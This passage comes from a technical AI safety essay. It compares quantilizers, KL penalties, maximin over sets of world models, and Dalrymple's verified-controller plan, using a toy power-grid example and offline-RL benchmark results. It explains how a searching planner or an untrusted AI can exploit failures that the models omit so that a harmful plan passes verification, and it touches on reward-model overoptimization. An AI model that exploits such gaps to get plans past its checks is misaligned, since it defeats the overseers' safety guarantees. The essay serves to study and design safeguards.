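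Maximin protects against every hidden cost within a budget that the designer has to supply, so the guarantee depends on an accurate value of ε. A designer who believed that ε was 0.1 would set q = 0.16 and expect at least 6.63, but the controller would earn 0.31.

### Allowing for hidden gains

So far, every hidden effect has been a cost. Carey extends Taylor's result to the case where an action can also be better than its estimate, by at most some amount g. The average under the base distribution may then hide a larger problem, because gains on some actions can offset costs on others. The guarantee becomes

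U(q) − ε/q − g · (1 − q)/q.

The last term comes from treating each action as if it starts with the maximum gain g and then loses some of it. These losses are never negative, and their average is at most ε + g. Since the density ratio is at most 1/q, the average loss under soft selection is at most (ε + g)/q. The designer then adds back the gain g that each action was assumed to start with.

Modest hidden gains can change the best q. With ε = 0.1 and no hidden gains, the best q for the grid is 0.16. If hidden gains can reach g = 1, the effective budget is 1.1 and the best q rises to 0.96, with a guarantee of about 4.71. Once g exceeds about 14.2, the best choice is imitation, as it is when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. The equivalence with maximin may therefore leave little room for selection when a controller's actions can have large benefits that the scoring ignores.

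### A KL penalty as a worst case

A KL penalty also corresponds to planning for a worst case, but over a different set of hidden costs. The link is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any function f:

log Σ γ(a) · exp(f(a)) = max over π of [ Σ π(a) · f(a) − KL(π‖γ) ].

The maximum is at least as large as the expression for any particular policy. Putting f = c/β and rearranging gives, for every policy π and every c,

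Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ β · KL(π‖γ) + β · log Σ γ(a) · exp(c(a)/β).

Now suppose the designer knows that Σ γ(a) · exp(c(a)/β) is at most 1. The last term is then zero or less, and the expected hidden cost is at most β · KL(π‖γ). An opponent can reach this limit by setting c(a) = β · log(π(a)/γ(a)), because the sum then adds up the probabilities π(a) and equals exactly 1. The penalized objective is therefore a worst-case value:

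Σ π(a) · U(a) − β · KL(π‖γ) = min over permitted c of Σ π(a) · [ U(a) − c(a) ].

Training a language model with a KL penalty is in effect a maximin calculation over this set, even if the developer added the penalty for another reason.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general version for agents that act over many steps. The result covers any convex penalty on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Maximizing reward minus this penalty has the same value as a game in which an opponent replaces the reward function but is penalized for moving it away from the original. The agent's policy is also optimal, without the penalty, for the worst reward function the opponent can choose.

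For a single decision, quantilizing fits the same pattern. The largest density ratio R(π) is a convex function of the policy, so ε · R(π) is a convex penalty. The opponent's own penalty is zero for hidden costs within the budget and infinite for those beyond it. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the policy's penalty from the set of uncertain rewards. This penalty is the set's support function, which here is the largest expected hidden cost that any member of the set can cause.

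The two opponents behave differently on the grid. The table gives the hidden costs (negative values are gains) in the balanced solution of each game, where neither the controller nor the opponent can gain by changing strategy.

| Plan | M2 value | Cost in the quantilizer's game, ε = 1.11 | Cost in the KL game, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 11 | 7.30 | 6.07 |
| C | 7 | 3.30 | 2.07 |
| B | 5 | 1.30 | 0.07 |
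| A | 4 | 0.30 | −0.93 |
| D | −10 | 0 | −14.93 |

The quantilizer's opponent lowers every plan in the slice to a value of 3.70 and leaves D unchanged. The KL opponent brings all five plans to 4.93, which raises A and D. In both games, the controller is indifferent between the plans it might choose. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses this indifference to check that a policy is optimal. In its example, an agent moves around a small map where it can collect a prize worth 5 or lose 1 by stepping into water. The opponent reduces the reward for moving towards the prize and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

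Because cuts must be balanced by increases, a plain KL penalty relies on the strong assumption that the base distribution does at least as well on average as estimated. The exponential is convex, so if the average of exp(c/β) is at most 1, the average of c is at most zero. The true grid violates this assumption, so it is outside the penalty's set of worlds for every β. With β = 4, the penalized objective is 4.93, which is a guarantee only for worlds in the set. On the true grid, the policy chooses plan E about 4.6 percent of the time and earns 0.30.

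A designer can allow for a net hidden cost by keeping the last term of the inequality. On the grid, that term is about 92.6 for β = 4, which lowers the guarantee to about −88. The term is large because the exponential gives enormous weight to the rare cost of 111. A cost of 92.6 on every plan would produce the same exponential average, so the designer could not use that figure to distinguish the two cases. The guarantee improves to 2.29 at β = 100 and approaches the 3.15 of pure imitation as β grows further. The KL penalty never guarantees more than imitation here, whereas the quantilizer guarantees 3.70 given only that the average hidden cost is 1.11.

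The same calculation explains why a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed errors in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. For these errors, the average of exp(c/β) is infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

Some penalties lie between the KL penalty and the quantilizer's limit on density ratios. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to α-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence at α = 1. A larger α penalizes high density ratios more heavily, and for α above 1 a power replaces the exponential in the opponent's constraint. At α = 3 the power is 1.5, so the limit is still finite for many heavy-tailed costs. Such a penalty might suit a designer who finds a quantilizer's hard cutoff inconvenient for training but doesn't trust an exponential average. It still requires more knowledge of rare harms than a quantilizer, which needs only the average cost.

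### Changed rewards and changed dynamics

A hidden cost can come from a misspecified value or an unmodeled error. For a single choice among complete plans, the budget ε covers both if it describes what happens when operators carry out their plans on the real grid. A quantilizer over whole-day plans therefore guards against changes in both rewards and dynamics. A KL penalty over complete plans does too, but only within the narrower set it assumes.

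Results for multi-step problems are more limited. Husain et al. and Brekelmans et al. let the opponent alter only the rewards, not the transition probabilities. Derman et al. likewise prove their equivalence for uncertain rewards with a known transition model.

An error in the dynamics is harder to guard against because the loss it causes depends on what the controller does next. Suppose the model gives a 1 percent chance that a switching operation leaves the grid strained, and the real chance is 10 percent. The expected loss from this error is 0.09 times the difference in value between a normal grid and a strained one. That difference may be small if the controller then cuts demand, and huge if it continues as planned. A penalty based only on how unusual the switching operation is can't account for those later actions.

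Quantilizing over many steps has the same restriction if the designer defines hidden costs state by state and trusts the transition model. The worst expected cost is then ε times the largest ratio between how often the controller visits a state and how often the operators would. But the dynamics limit how often the controller can visit each state, so the maximin policy may differ from any rule that samples from the top fraction of states.

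Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove results for both kinds of change. They study maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions. Training with this bonus on a reward function gives a policy that also does well on a set of similar reward functions. For changed dynamics, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

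(1/T) · log r + (entropy of the next state),

where r is the original reward and T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes the agent prefer reliable rewards. An even chance of 1 or 100 has the same average logarithm as a certain reward of 10, although its mean is 50.5. The entropy term favours states whose successors are already unpredictable, which gives an opponent less to exploit.

With this change, the penalized objective is a lower bound on the reward under every transition model in a set that grows with the policy's randomness, so a larger bonus for randomness protects against larger changes in the dynamics. But computing the pessimistic reward generally requires a good model of how random the dynamics are, which is awkward when the dynamics are in doubt. The term for that randomness can be omitted only if the dynamics are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge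 that their set differs from the KL balls common in robust control, and that the policy may not be robust to those.

The dynamics theorem requires all rewards to be positive, so an unexpected transition can at worst reduce a reward almost to zero. The theorem can cover a disaster such as a blackout only if the designer knows the greatest possible loss in advance and shifts the reward scale so that even this loss counts as a small positive reward.

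The reward theorem also led to two puzzling conclusions. Eysenbach and Levine write that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward function used in training, and their plots suggest that a stronger entropy bonus can reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to using entropy instead of a divergence. For n actions, the entropy of a policy equals log n minus its KL divergence from uniform choice. The constant log n doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the value of the objective and so the set of rewards under which the policy is guaranteed at least that value. With the divergence, the set includes the original reward, and stronger regularization enlarges the set, as one would expect.

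This correction also shows that the base distribution behind an entropy bonus is uniform choice among all available actions, which few designers would trust on a power grid. Choosing among the five plans at random would earn an average of −18.8 in the true world, with an average hidden cost of 22.2 instead of 1.11. The theorem is still valid, but it measures safety relative to a bad starting point.

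### The fact that the set has to contain

These results show that a designer can express soft selection as worst-case planning over a set of models. Quantilizing is maximin over the models whose hidden costs satisfy Σ γ(a) · c(a) ≤ ε. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could include the same condition, since it can restrict one relation and leave everything else open. In this sense, soft optimization does not need a theory separate from that of worst-case planning.

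Worst-case planning is not always equivalent to soft selection. Maximin over an arbitrary set of models is equivalent to penalizing policies, but the penalty may not keep the controller close to what people do. For the set containing M1, M2 and their mixtures, the penalty relative to M1 is how much lower the policy's expected value is under M2. This penalty doesn't depend on the base probabilities, and the maximin plan is E.

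The inequality containing γ, which turns maximin into a quantilizer, is about how often people choose each action and how those choices turn out. A physical model of the grid describes transmission lines, generators and demand, and it would be the same whether the operators chose plan E every day or never. Two grids with identical equipment could need different values of q because their operators have different habits.

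Adding a model of the operators would supply γ but not ε. The budget ε concerns harm that the world model fails to predict, so the designer cannot calculate it by running that model on the operators' choices. Evidence for ε has to come from outside the model, such as from records of past operation. A verifier can assume the resulting figure and prove a bound from it, but people have to judge whether the figure is right.

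## Errors that lie outside the set of models

A maximin planner that has only the grid models M1 and M2 chooses plan E, which scores at least 11 points under both models but actually gets −100. The search makes such a result likely because it favors plans that score well under every model in the set, including plans that fail in ways none of the models include.

### How search finds the gap

Suppose that plan C keeps spare generating capacity running, which lowers its score by 4 points a day, and that the capacity's only use is to stop a cascade of failures. Neither model includes cascades, so the spare capacity has no benefit in either. Without it, plan C would score 12 under M1 and 11 under M2, the same as plan E. The planner would remove the capacity even with no information about cascades, because it drops any precaution whose purpose the models omit. In the models, such a precaution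 only lowers the score.

Some precautions are useless, and dropping them improves the plan. But the planner can't distinguish these from precautions against hazards that all its models omit, because the models give the same scores in both cases.

A longer search makes the problem worse. Suppose one candidate plan in a thousand lacks a vital precaution and therefore outscores every sound plan. A planner that compares 10 randomly drawn candidates has a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99 percent. If these plans make up a thousandth of the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one at most 1 percent of the time, however many candidates there are.

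Adding every mixture of the models to the set does not help, because a cascade with zero probability under every model also has zero probability under every mixture.

Adding models helps only if their omissions differ. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if each of two redundant safety components fails with probability 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². Likewise, if two models each independently omitted one serious danger in ten, only one in a hundred would be missing from both. But M1 and M2 differ only in how demand responds to prices. They share a description of the equipment, so both omit whatever that description omits. A designer should not assume that the errors of separately built models are independent, but experiments can measure how much they overlap.

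### Enlarging the set

A designer who worries that the set omits some failures can add more. The table compares the lower expectations of the five plans under the original set and four enlarged sets, with −100 as the worst possible value.

| Plan | M1 and M2 only | Cascade added | Any plan may fail | Equal failure chance of 0.1 | Failure chance higher for rare plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −100 | −6.4 | 3.6 |
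| B | 5 | 5 | −100 | −5.5 | 4.3 |
| C | 7 | 7 | −100 | −3.7 | 5.6 |
| D | −10 | −10 | −100 | −19.0 | −14.5 |
| E | 11 | −100 | −100 | −0.1 | −11.2 |

If the designer adds a third model that includes the missing cascade and otherwise matches M2, maximin picks plan C and gets 7, the best result available in the true world. The designer has to know that cascades can happen, but not how likely they are. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, point to the same advantage in finance. A standard model of market prices leaves out sudden crises, and nobody can give such a crisis a believable probability, but a set of models can still include it.

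It is hard to learn what the models leave out. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft of Dalrymple's plan posted under his online name, davidad, proposed AI services that search for sequences of events that the formal model accepts but that people would find very surprising. On the grid, such a service might show engineers a day on which plan E runs the lines close to their limits and nothing trips. An engineer who has seen a cascade would object, and the modellers could then add cascades to the model. The method can therefore reveal dangers that people know about but have not written down. It helps much less with a danger that nobody has imagined, because the model's forecast would then surprise no one.

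Engineers have also learned of failures missing from their models when those failures happened. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Learning this way loses many points on the grid. Plan C earns 3 points a day more than plan A, the operators' usual choice, so a single day of plan E wipes out about 35 days of that advantage. The planner may then choose another plan whose failure is still missing from the enlarged set of models.

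The designer might instead admit that any plan could fail for unknown reasons and, for each plan, add a model in which that plan scores −100. Every plan then has the same lower expectation, so maximin does not rank one above another. If leaving the controller off has a known value of zero, the maximin choice is to leave it off. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad expects this kind of result, where the "AI system does nothing", to be the most likely way for his approach to fail. He thinks some valuable tasks can avoid it, such as having robots install solar panels, provided they do not hurt animals, permanently alter buildings or talk to people outside a fixed script.

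Choosing at random breaks the tie if only one plan can fail at a time, because an opponent has to guess which plan the controller will draw. But the best mixture gives all five plans nearly equal chances, between 19 and 23 percent, and guarantees only −17.7. The mixture hedges against failures without any information about which plans are likely to fail. If all the plans can fail together, this small gain disappears.

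Some guarantees hold in every possible world. A verifier could prove, for example, that the controller never sends more than one switching command a minute, because this depends only on the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues place such guarantees at the top of their scale of safety for world models, since they need no model. But they point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs do to the world. A limit on switching commands may make a cascade less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

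A less extreme repair gives every plan the same chance ε of an unknown failure worth −100. If L(p) is a plan's lower expectation under the original models, its new value is

(1 − ε) · L(p) − 100ε.

With ε = 0.1, plan E scores 0.9 · 11 − 10 = −0.1 and plan C scores 0.9 · 7 − 10 = −3.7. The formula shrinks all the values by the same factor and subtracts the same amount, so no ε below 1 changes their order. The choice of ε can only change whether the controller should act at all. Plan E is worth more than doing nothing when ε is below about 9.1 percent.

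To change the choice of plan, the chance of failure has to differ between plans. The operators' record offers one way to set it. Suppose their overall rate of serious unknown failures is at most r per day. If γ(p) is the probability that they choose plan p, and f(p) is the chance that p then fails, the product γ(p) · f(p) can't exceed r. Therefore

f(p) ≤ r / γ(p).

With r = 0.002, plan A can fail at most 0.4 percent of the time, because the operators choose it on half of all days. Plan E could fail up to 20 percent of the time without pushing the overall rate above r. If the designer assumes the worst permitted rate for each plan, C is best (last column of the table). C is best for r between about 0.0004 and 0.0055, B is best from there to about 0.0070, and A is best above that. On this grid E always fails and the operators choose it one day in a hundred, so the correct value of r is 0.01.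 With that value the rule picks A, which earns 4.

This repair brings back the base distribution. The rule still picks a single plan because it lets each plan use the whole failure budget. If the plans shared one budget, maximin would be equivalent to quantilizing. In both cases, the rule protects against E because the operators rarely choose it.

A designer could use a different warning sign, such as how heavily a plan loads the transmission lines. That might work better than rarity, but the designer would have to know that heavy loads are dangerous, which is already part of knowing about the missing failure. Using rarity doesn't require that knowledge, but it penalizes good new ideas as much as bad ones. A plan that no operator has ever chosen gets a possible failure rate of 100 percent, so the controller will never discover a safe and profitable plan that people have overlooked.

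### Error rates under selection

If a model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues is (1 − ε)^n, which is the same for all verified policies of the same length. It can be a reason to prefer shorter plans or not to act at all, but it can't distinguish plan E from plan C.

If the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities over n steps gives the bound. As long as the model is right throughout, the policy behaves as the verifier proved. The proof doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent, but the probability of error must be at most ε in every situation the policy brings about.

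In the grid example, each day is one step, and M2 counts as wrong when its forecast for the chosen plan is wrong. M2 is wrong only about plan E, which the operators choose on 1 percent of days, so a long record of their work would give ε = 0.01. The formula then gives a probability of at least 74 percent that the model stays right for 30 days. But a maximin controller picks E every day, so the model fails on the first day and the true probability is zero.

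Whether a measured ε applies to a new controller depends on the kind of error. A storm stronger than any model allows is equally likely whichever plan the controller picks, so a rate measured on days when the operators ran the grid applies to other policies too. The chance of an error about how the grid responds to a plan depends on the plan, so a rate measured under the operators may not apply to a new controller. Error rates can also change once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which could invalidate a failure rate measured in test drives.

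Soft selection lets a designer use the error rate measured under the operators. In Taylor's bound for quantilizers, let the hidden cost be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. A quantilizer then encounters model errors at most 1/q times as often as the operators do. If the operators' rate is 1 percent a day and q = 0.2, the quantilizer's rate is at most 5 percent a day, provided each day starts afresh. The guaranteed probability of avoiding model errors for 30 days is then 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for the policy the controller follows, unlike the 74 percent calculated from the operators' rate.

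Another protection is to keep the system where its model is reliable. In the most ambitious case that Dalrymple and colleagues consider, a verifier proves that the world model is a faithful simplification of physics, and the specification forbids the system to leave the domain where physicists have good reason to trust their theories. A grid designer could similarly forbid line loads beyond the range that engineers have tested. Such a limit keeps the system away from errors outside the boundary, but the planner can still search without restriction inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would leave gaps. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as the laws of physics.

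Kolly and Segerie state the requirement in terms of distance, and ask for a set of models large enough that reality is not too far from it. One way to measure this is the largest difference δ between the probabilities that the nearest model and the real world give to any event. The plan's true value can then fall short of that model's forecast by at most

δ · (best possible score − worst possible score).

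If grid scores run from −100 to 20, keeping the shortfall within 1 point requires δ to be below about 0.8 percent. Unlike (1 − ε)^n, this bound accounts for how bad an error can be. But δ also depends on the plan. M2 correctly forecasts the value of plans A to D, which operators usually choose, so the set is close to reality for those plans. For plan E, which the search selects, the forecast is 111 points too high, so δ is at least 0.92 and the set is very far from reality.

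### Specifications that can be fully met

Dalrymple and colleagues try to "relieve optimisation pressure" through the specification. They rule out specifications with unlimited scores, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example of protecting a person's hearing. Keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough, and checking this takes no theory of music. A system that already plays at 70 decibels has no reason under this specification to look for a way to reach 60.

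This helps if the requirement is easy to meet and the search stops once it is met. A limit on the score removes the reward for exceeding the limit, but the controller still has the full incentive to reach it. On the grid, suppose the specification requires a value of at least 4 under every model. Plans A, B, C and E pass, and all but E are safe. If the required value is 6, only C and E pass. If it is 8, only E passes, so the controller must choose the disaster to satisfy the specification, even though it can satisfy it completely.

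The result also depends on how the controller picks among the plans that pass. If it picks the most useful one, it picks E at all of these thresholds. The early draft of Dalrymple's plan makes a similar choice, using a bargaining procedure to select a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. If all the stakeholders want a well-run grid and judge plans by their lower expectations, E is the only Pareto-optimal plan. The controller may therefore still search hard for plans that serve the other goals, even when the safety requirements are fully satisfied.

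In a comment about training language models, davidad described a way around this. A system could first require every output to pass a threshold, and only then minimize the KL divergence from the base distribution. In theory, this is equivalent to sampling from the base distribution and discarding whatever fails. With a threshold of 6 on the grid, the controller would choose C fifteen times out of sixteen and E once, in proportion to their base probabilities. He warned that the method would be hard to carry out with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, because the system would already have narrowed its outputs to a few high-scoring ones before the penalty took effect.

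### A milder kind of optimization

In the discussion under *An Open Agency Architecture*, a commenter restated part of the plan as a single theorem about a policy for a toy task. The task is to put two strawberries that are identical cell by cell, but not molecule by molecule, on a plate. The theorem is that the policy does this, and has no other large effect, with fairly high probability under every model in a convex set. An untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof. The hope is that for any harmful policy, some model in the set predicts the harm, so the theorem does not hold for that policy.

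The commenter thought most of the difficulty lay in the set of models. It has to contain enough ordinary probability for some workable policy to pass, and enough worst-case reasoning to stop every harmful one. If that is possible, the commenter told Dalrymple, there should be a small example in which the only policies that pass perform a new kind of optimization "that is neither meliorization nor satisfaction and that is somehow more mild". Meliorization means moving to any plan that improves on the present one, and satisfaction here means accepting any plan that is good enough. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate, though the commenter acknowledged that they might have misunderstood each other.

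The grid with M1 and M2 is not such an example, because both models rate E highly and maximin over them is not mild. The set of hidden costs for which quantilizing is a maximin choice comes closer, since the best policy for that set spreads its choices over several plans. But this mildness comes from the operators' habits, which enter the set through the base distribution. A set built only from physical models would need, for every harmful plan, a model that predicts the harm, which is the same as adding every missing failure in advance.

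The commenter also noted that the search works against the proof, because "something that can find that policy is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A reply defending the plan distinguished known science from unknown science. An AI might work out from existing evidence that the best current theory is wrong in some exploitable way, but the reply suggested that there are few such holes, because existing data leave most open questions in physics undecided. The design adds a further barrier. The central planner learns about the world only through the formal model, so it cannot deliberately exploit a fact that the model leaves out.

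These replies address deliberate exploitation, but a planner can drop the spare capacity in plan C without having any information about cascades. The barrier is also incomplete because, in Kolly and Segerie's account of the plan, pretrained language models supply initial ideas for the search, and they may well have information that the formal model omits. A language model that favoured harmful policies could suggest ones that exploit the omission.

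### Leaving part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is the strongest reply to the claim that a set of models always omits some possible errors. Kosoy's hypotheses can leave part of the world unspecified, so the set can include a failure nobody has thought of, as long as it happens in that part.

Suppose that under one hypothesis, M2 is correct while every transmission line carries less than 90 percent of its rated load, and what happens at higher loads is left unspecified. Plan E loads one line to 95 percent, so anything could happen, and its lower expectation falls to −100. Plan C never loads a line above 80 percent. Maximin therefore picks C and earns 7, even though the designer doesn't know about cascades.

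If an infra-Bayesian agent gives the cautious hypothesis a prior probability of w and the original set the rest, plan E is worth 11(1 − w) − 100w, while C is worth 7 under both hypotheses. C is therefore the better choice once w exceeds only 3.6 percent. The two hypotheses make the same predictions at ordinary loads, so a long run of ordinary days provides no evidence against the cautious one.

This improves on listing failures one by one, and it weakens the case for soft optimization. But the designer still has to decide what to leave open. The 90 percent limit protects the controller because the missing failure happens to involve heavy loads. If plan E instead triggers a fault in the household battery control software at ordinary loads, M2 is still correct under the hypothesis, so the planner chooses E again. A hypothesis that leaves open whatever operators have rarely tried would protect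 against both kinds of failure, but it uses the base distribution.

In a post that Dalrymple proofread and Kosoy commented on, Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism "does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns", which they define as facts that people don't even consider. They recommend it for known unknowns that are hard to assign probabilities to. This is slightly too pessimistic, because an open hypothesis does cover the unknown unknowns that occur where the designer already doubted the model, though it gives no protection where the designer was confident and wrong.

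### Doubts about the model itself

Some sceptics think the problem arises earlier, because nobody will be able to build a world model that is both predictive and understandable. In *An Open Agency Architecture*, Dalrymple (davidad) assumes the opposite. His Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train an infra-Bayesian world model that is accurate enough about what matters and that a group of people fully understands. He used to object that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but in a comment on the post he said that he now finds good enough models plausible, though they would quite likely require credal sets or something similar.

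Kolly and Segerie list several obstacles. The model may need a large part of human knowledge, most of which is not in a form a computer can run. It has to combine theories at many scales, since simulating even a room molecule by molecule is not feasible. As far as they knew in 2023, nobody had run any infra-Bayesian simulation. Aryal and colleagues have since built a small agent, but it is still very far from being able to run a power grid. Kolly and Segerie also report Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood her original series of posts on the theory. If so, very few people could check whether a large infra-Bayesian model had left something out.

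Dalrymple had compared the cost of the simulation to that of the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer, commenting on the post, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy to build. The reviewer also doubted that the method could produce even a robot factory with a proof of safety, which they considered close to the minimum that useful AI would have to deliver. Most technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, and the reviewer wanted small prototypes that would test the main doubts early. That seems like good advice whoever is right, since a failed prototype would be cheap and a successful one would persuade many doubters.

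A cautious system still needs to make predictions. Suppose an AI system writes software for an office computer, and the specification says that the software must not hide what programs are running. The world model has to distinguish harmless code from code that exploits an unknown flaw in the operating system. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to reject both, and the AI can't deliver any software. A proof that the whole operating system has no such flaws would solve the problem, but it would be expensive.

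Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only the detail that its specification requires, and that its predictions don't have to be precise. This is convincing when the specification is narrow. For example, engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the city around it. The reply is less convincing for a specification about harm to people, because harm can happen in many ways and the modellers have to be right about which ones they can leave out of a narrow model. Progress in AI will probably make large formal models much easier to write, which answers part of the reviewer's objection, but it would not by itself show the modellers which causes of harm they have missed.

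The sceptics expect the model to be too weak, which would be fairly easy to notice. In his 2022 draft, davidad argued that if any of his hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for a model that predicts too little, because its guarantees would be too low to justify using the controller, but doubtful for one that predicts well almost everywhere, such as M1 or M2. Both would pass a test on most of the operators' days, and plan E would be certified under either one with a margin that looks like success.

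## What experiments show about the two safeguards

Researchers have tried both safeguards on learned models, mainly in two areas. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to control something, usually a simulated robot, from a fixed record of past behaviour. In language model training, a system learns to write answers that score well under a model of human judgement. Plan E is invented, but these experiments can show whether real models also agree with each other while being wrong.

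Offline reinforcement learning is closer to the power grid example than language model training is. It often uses a learned world model, it has a record of earlier behaviour that can serve as a base distribution, and the agent can't experiment. It mostly tests errors in m, the probabilities of outcomes, whereas language model training mostly tests errors in u, the score of an outcome, because the model's answer is itself the outcome and there is little else to predict.

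Neither area of research has a verifier. The set of models is usually an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The builders of a verified controller would instead try to choose models that cover different ways the world could be. Most of these experiments also report average results, which can hide a rare disaster.

### Pessimism and imitation in offline reinforcement learning

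An offline agent has to estimate the value of actions that don't appear in its recorded data. If it overestimates an action's value, it will prefer that action, and no experience will correct the estimate.

Some methods use a learned dynamics model pessimistically. MOPO lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL goes further and treats every poorly known situation as leading to a bad end state. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains an opponent to alter the learned dynamics in ways that hurt the agent, an approach that resembles robust planning.

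Other methods keep the agent near the recorded behaviour. TD3+BC adds a reward for imitating recorded actions, while SPIBB copies the earlier controller wherever there are too few data to justify a change. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the record doesn't support. COMBO combines CQL's approach with a learned dynamics model, so it uses elements of both safeguards.

The usual benchmark, D4RL, has three simulated walking robots and scores each method so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for eight methods on twelve datasets. MOReL, TD3+BC and SPIBB are not among them, so plain imitation and CQL are the nearest substitutes for the methods that stay close to the record. The table shows each score averaged over the three robots for seven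 of the eight methods.

| Method | Safeguard | Random data | Medium data | Mixed data | Medium and expert data | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Pure imitation | 2.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 62.7 | 36.5 |
| CQL | Low values for unsupported actions | 14.0 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| EDAC | Lowest of several value estimates | 23.4 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOPO | Penalty for uncertain dynamics | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
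| MOBILE | Penalty for uncertain dynamics | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial dynamics | 21.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| COMBO | Both | 21.2 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 101.5 | 66.8 |

Pure imitation performs by far the worst, especially on the mixed data, which come from a controller that was still learning. It copies an average of the controller's good and bad behaviour, although an agent could pick out the good behaviour from the same data.

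The other scores don't favour either safeguard. MOPO and MOBILE both penalize uncertain dynamics, yet they differ by about 10 points, which is more than the gap between MOPO and CQL. EDAC, which has no dynamics model, comes second. It takes the lowest of several value estimates, and Sims and colleagues explain that this penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones. Taking the worst case over an ensemble can therefore keep a policy close to a base distribution.

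How the methods rank depends on the quality of the data. CQL beats MOPO and RAMBO when the data include an expert's behavior, and loses to both when the data are random. A pessimistic method can also do worse than pure imitation. With medium and expert data for the walker robot, RAMBO scored 56.7 and pure imitation scored 90.1.

### Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones

Sims and colleagues tested whether pessimism helps because the learned dynamics are wrong. They trained agents inside the true simulator, where pessimism should be unnecessary if that explanation is right, and changed nothing else. With the true dynamics, the penalties for uncertainty drop to zero, so all methods that rely on them become the same procedure. The average score on nine datasets fell from 96.7 for MOBILE with its learned model to 38.5 with the true dynamics. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the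 score on medium data fell from 106.6 to 17.2.

The cause was that these methods simulate only a few steps at a time, always starting from a recorded state, to stop errors from building up. Some states can be reached only at the last step, so the agent never tries an action there, but it still uses their estimated values to update the values of earlier states. Nothing corrects these estimates, and because the agent chooses actions that lead to high estimated values, it moves toward the states whose values are most overestimated. The overestimates then spread until the values grow without limit.

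Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world where simulations stopped after 10 steps of a 30-step task. Correcting the values of the states at the edge of reach eliminated the failure, although this changed the values of only 0.4 percent of states. Their method, RAVL, takes the lowest of several value estimates and doesn't penalize uncertain dynamics. It averaged 93.8 with the learned dynamics and 96.0 with the true ones.

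Uncertainty about dynamics tends to be highest far from the data, where most of the neglected states also are. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident. The benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that pessimism about dynamics protects an agent from wrong dynamics. They aren't evidence that such pessimism is useless either, since the learned models for these robots were already very accurate. Sims and colleagues expect both wrong dynamics and neglected states to matter elsewhere.

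A verifier that computed a plan's exact lower expectation over the whole period would not make this mistake, but one that simulated ten steps and used a learned estimate for the rest could make it even with a perfect world model.

A more recent paper, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), treats the problem as real but avoids it differently. It uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulation, letting it run for as long as the model seems reliable, whereas an earlier method called TATU stopped after at most five steps. This suggests that a designer can replace some pessimism with better planning.

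### Worst-case scoring with and without a KL penalty

If developers train a language model too hard against a reward model, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, a form of Goodhart's law.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how far an ensemble prevents overoptimization. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for true human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. They then trained five smaller reward models on those labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to match roughly how often human raters disagree. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

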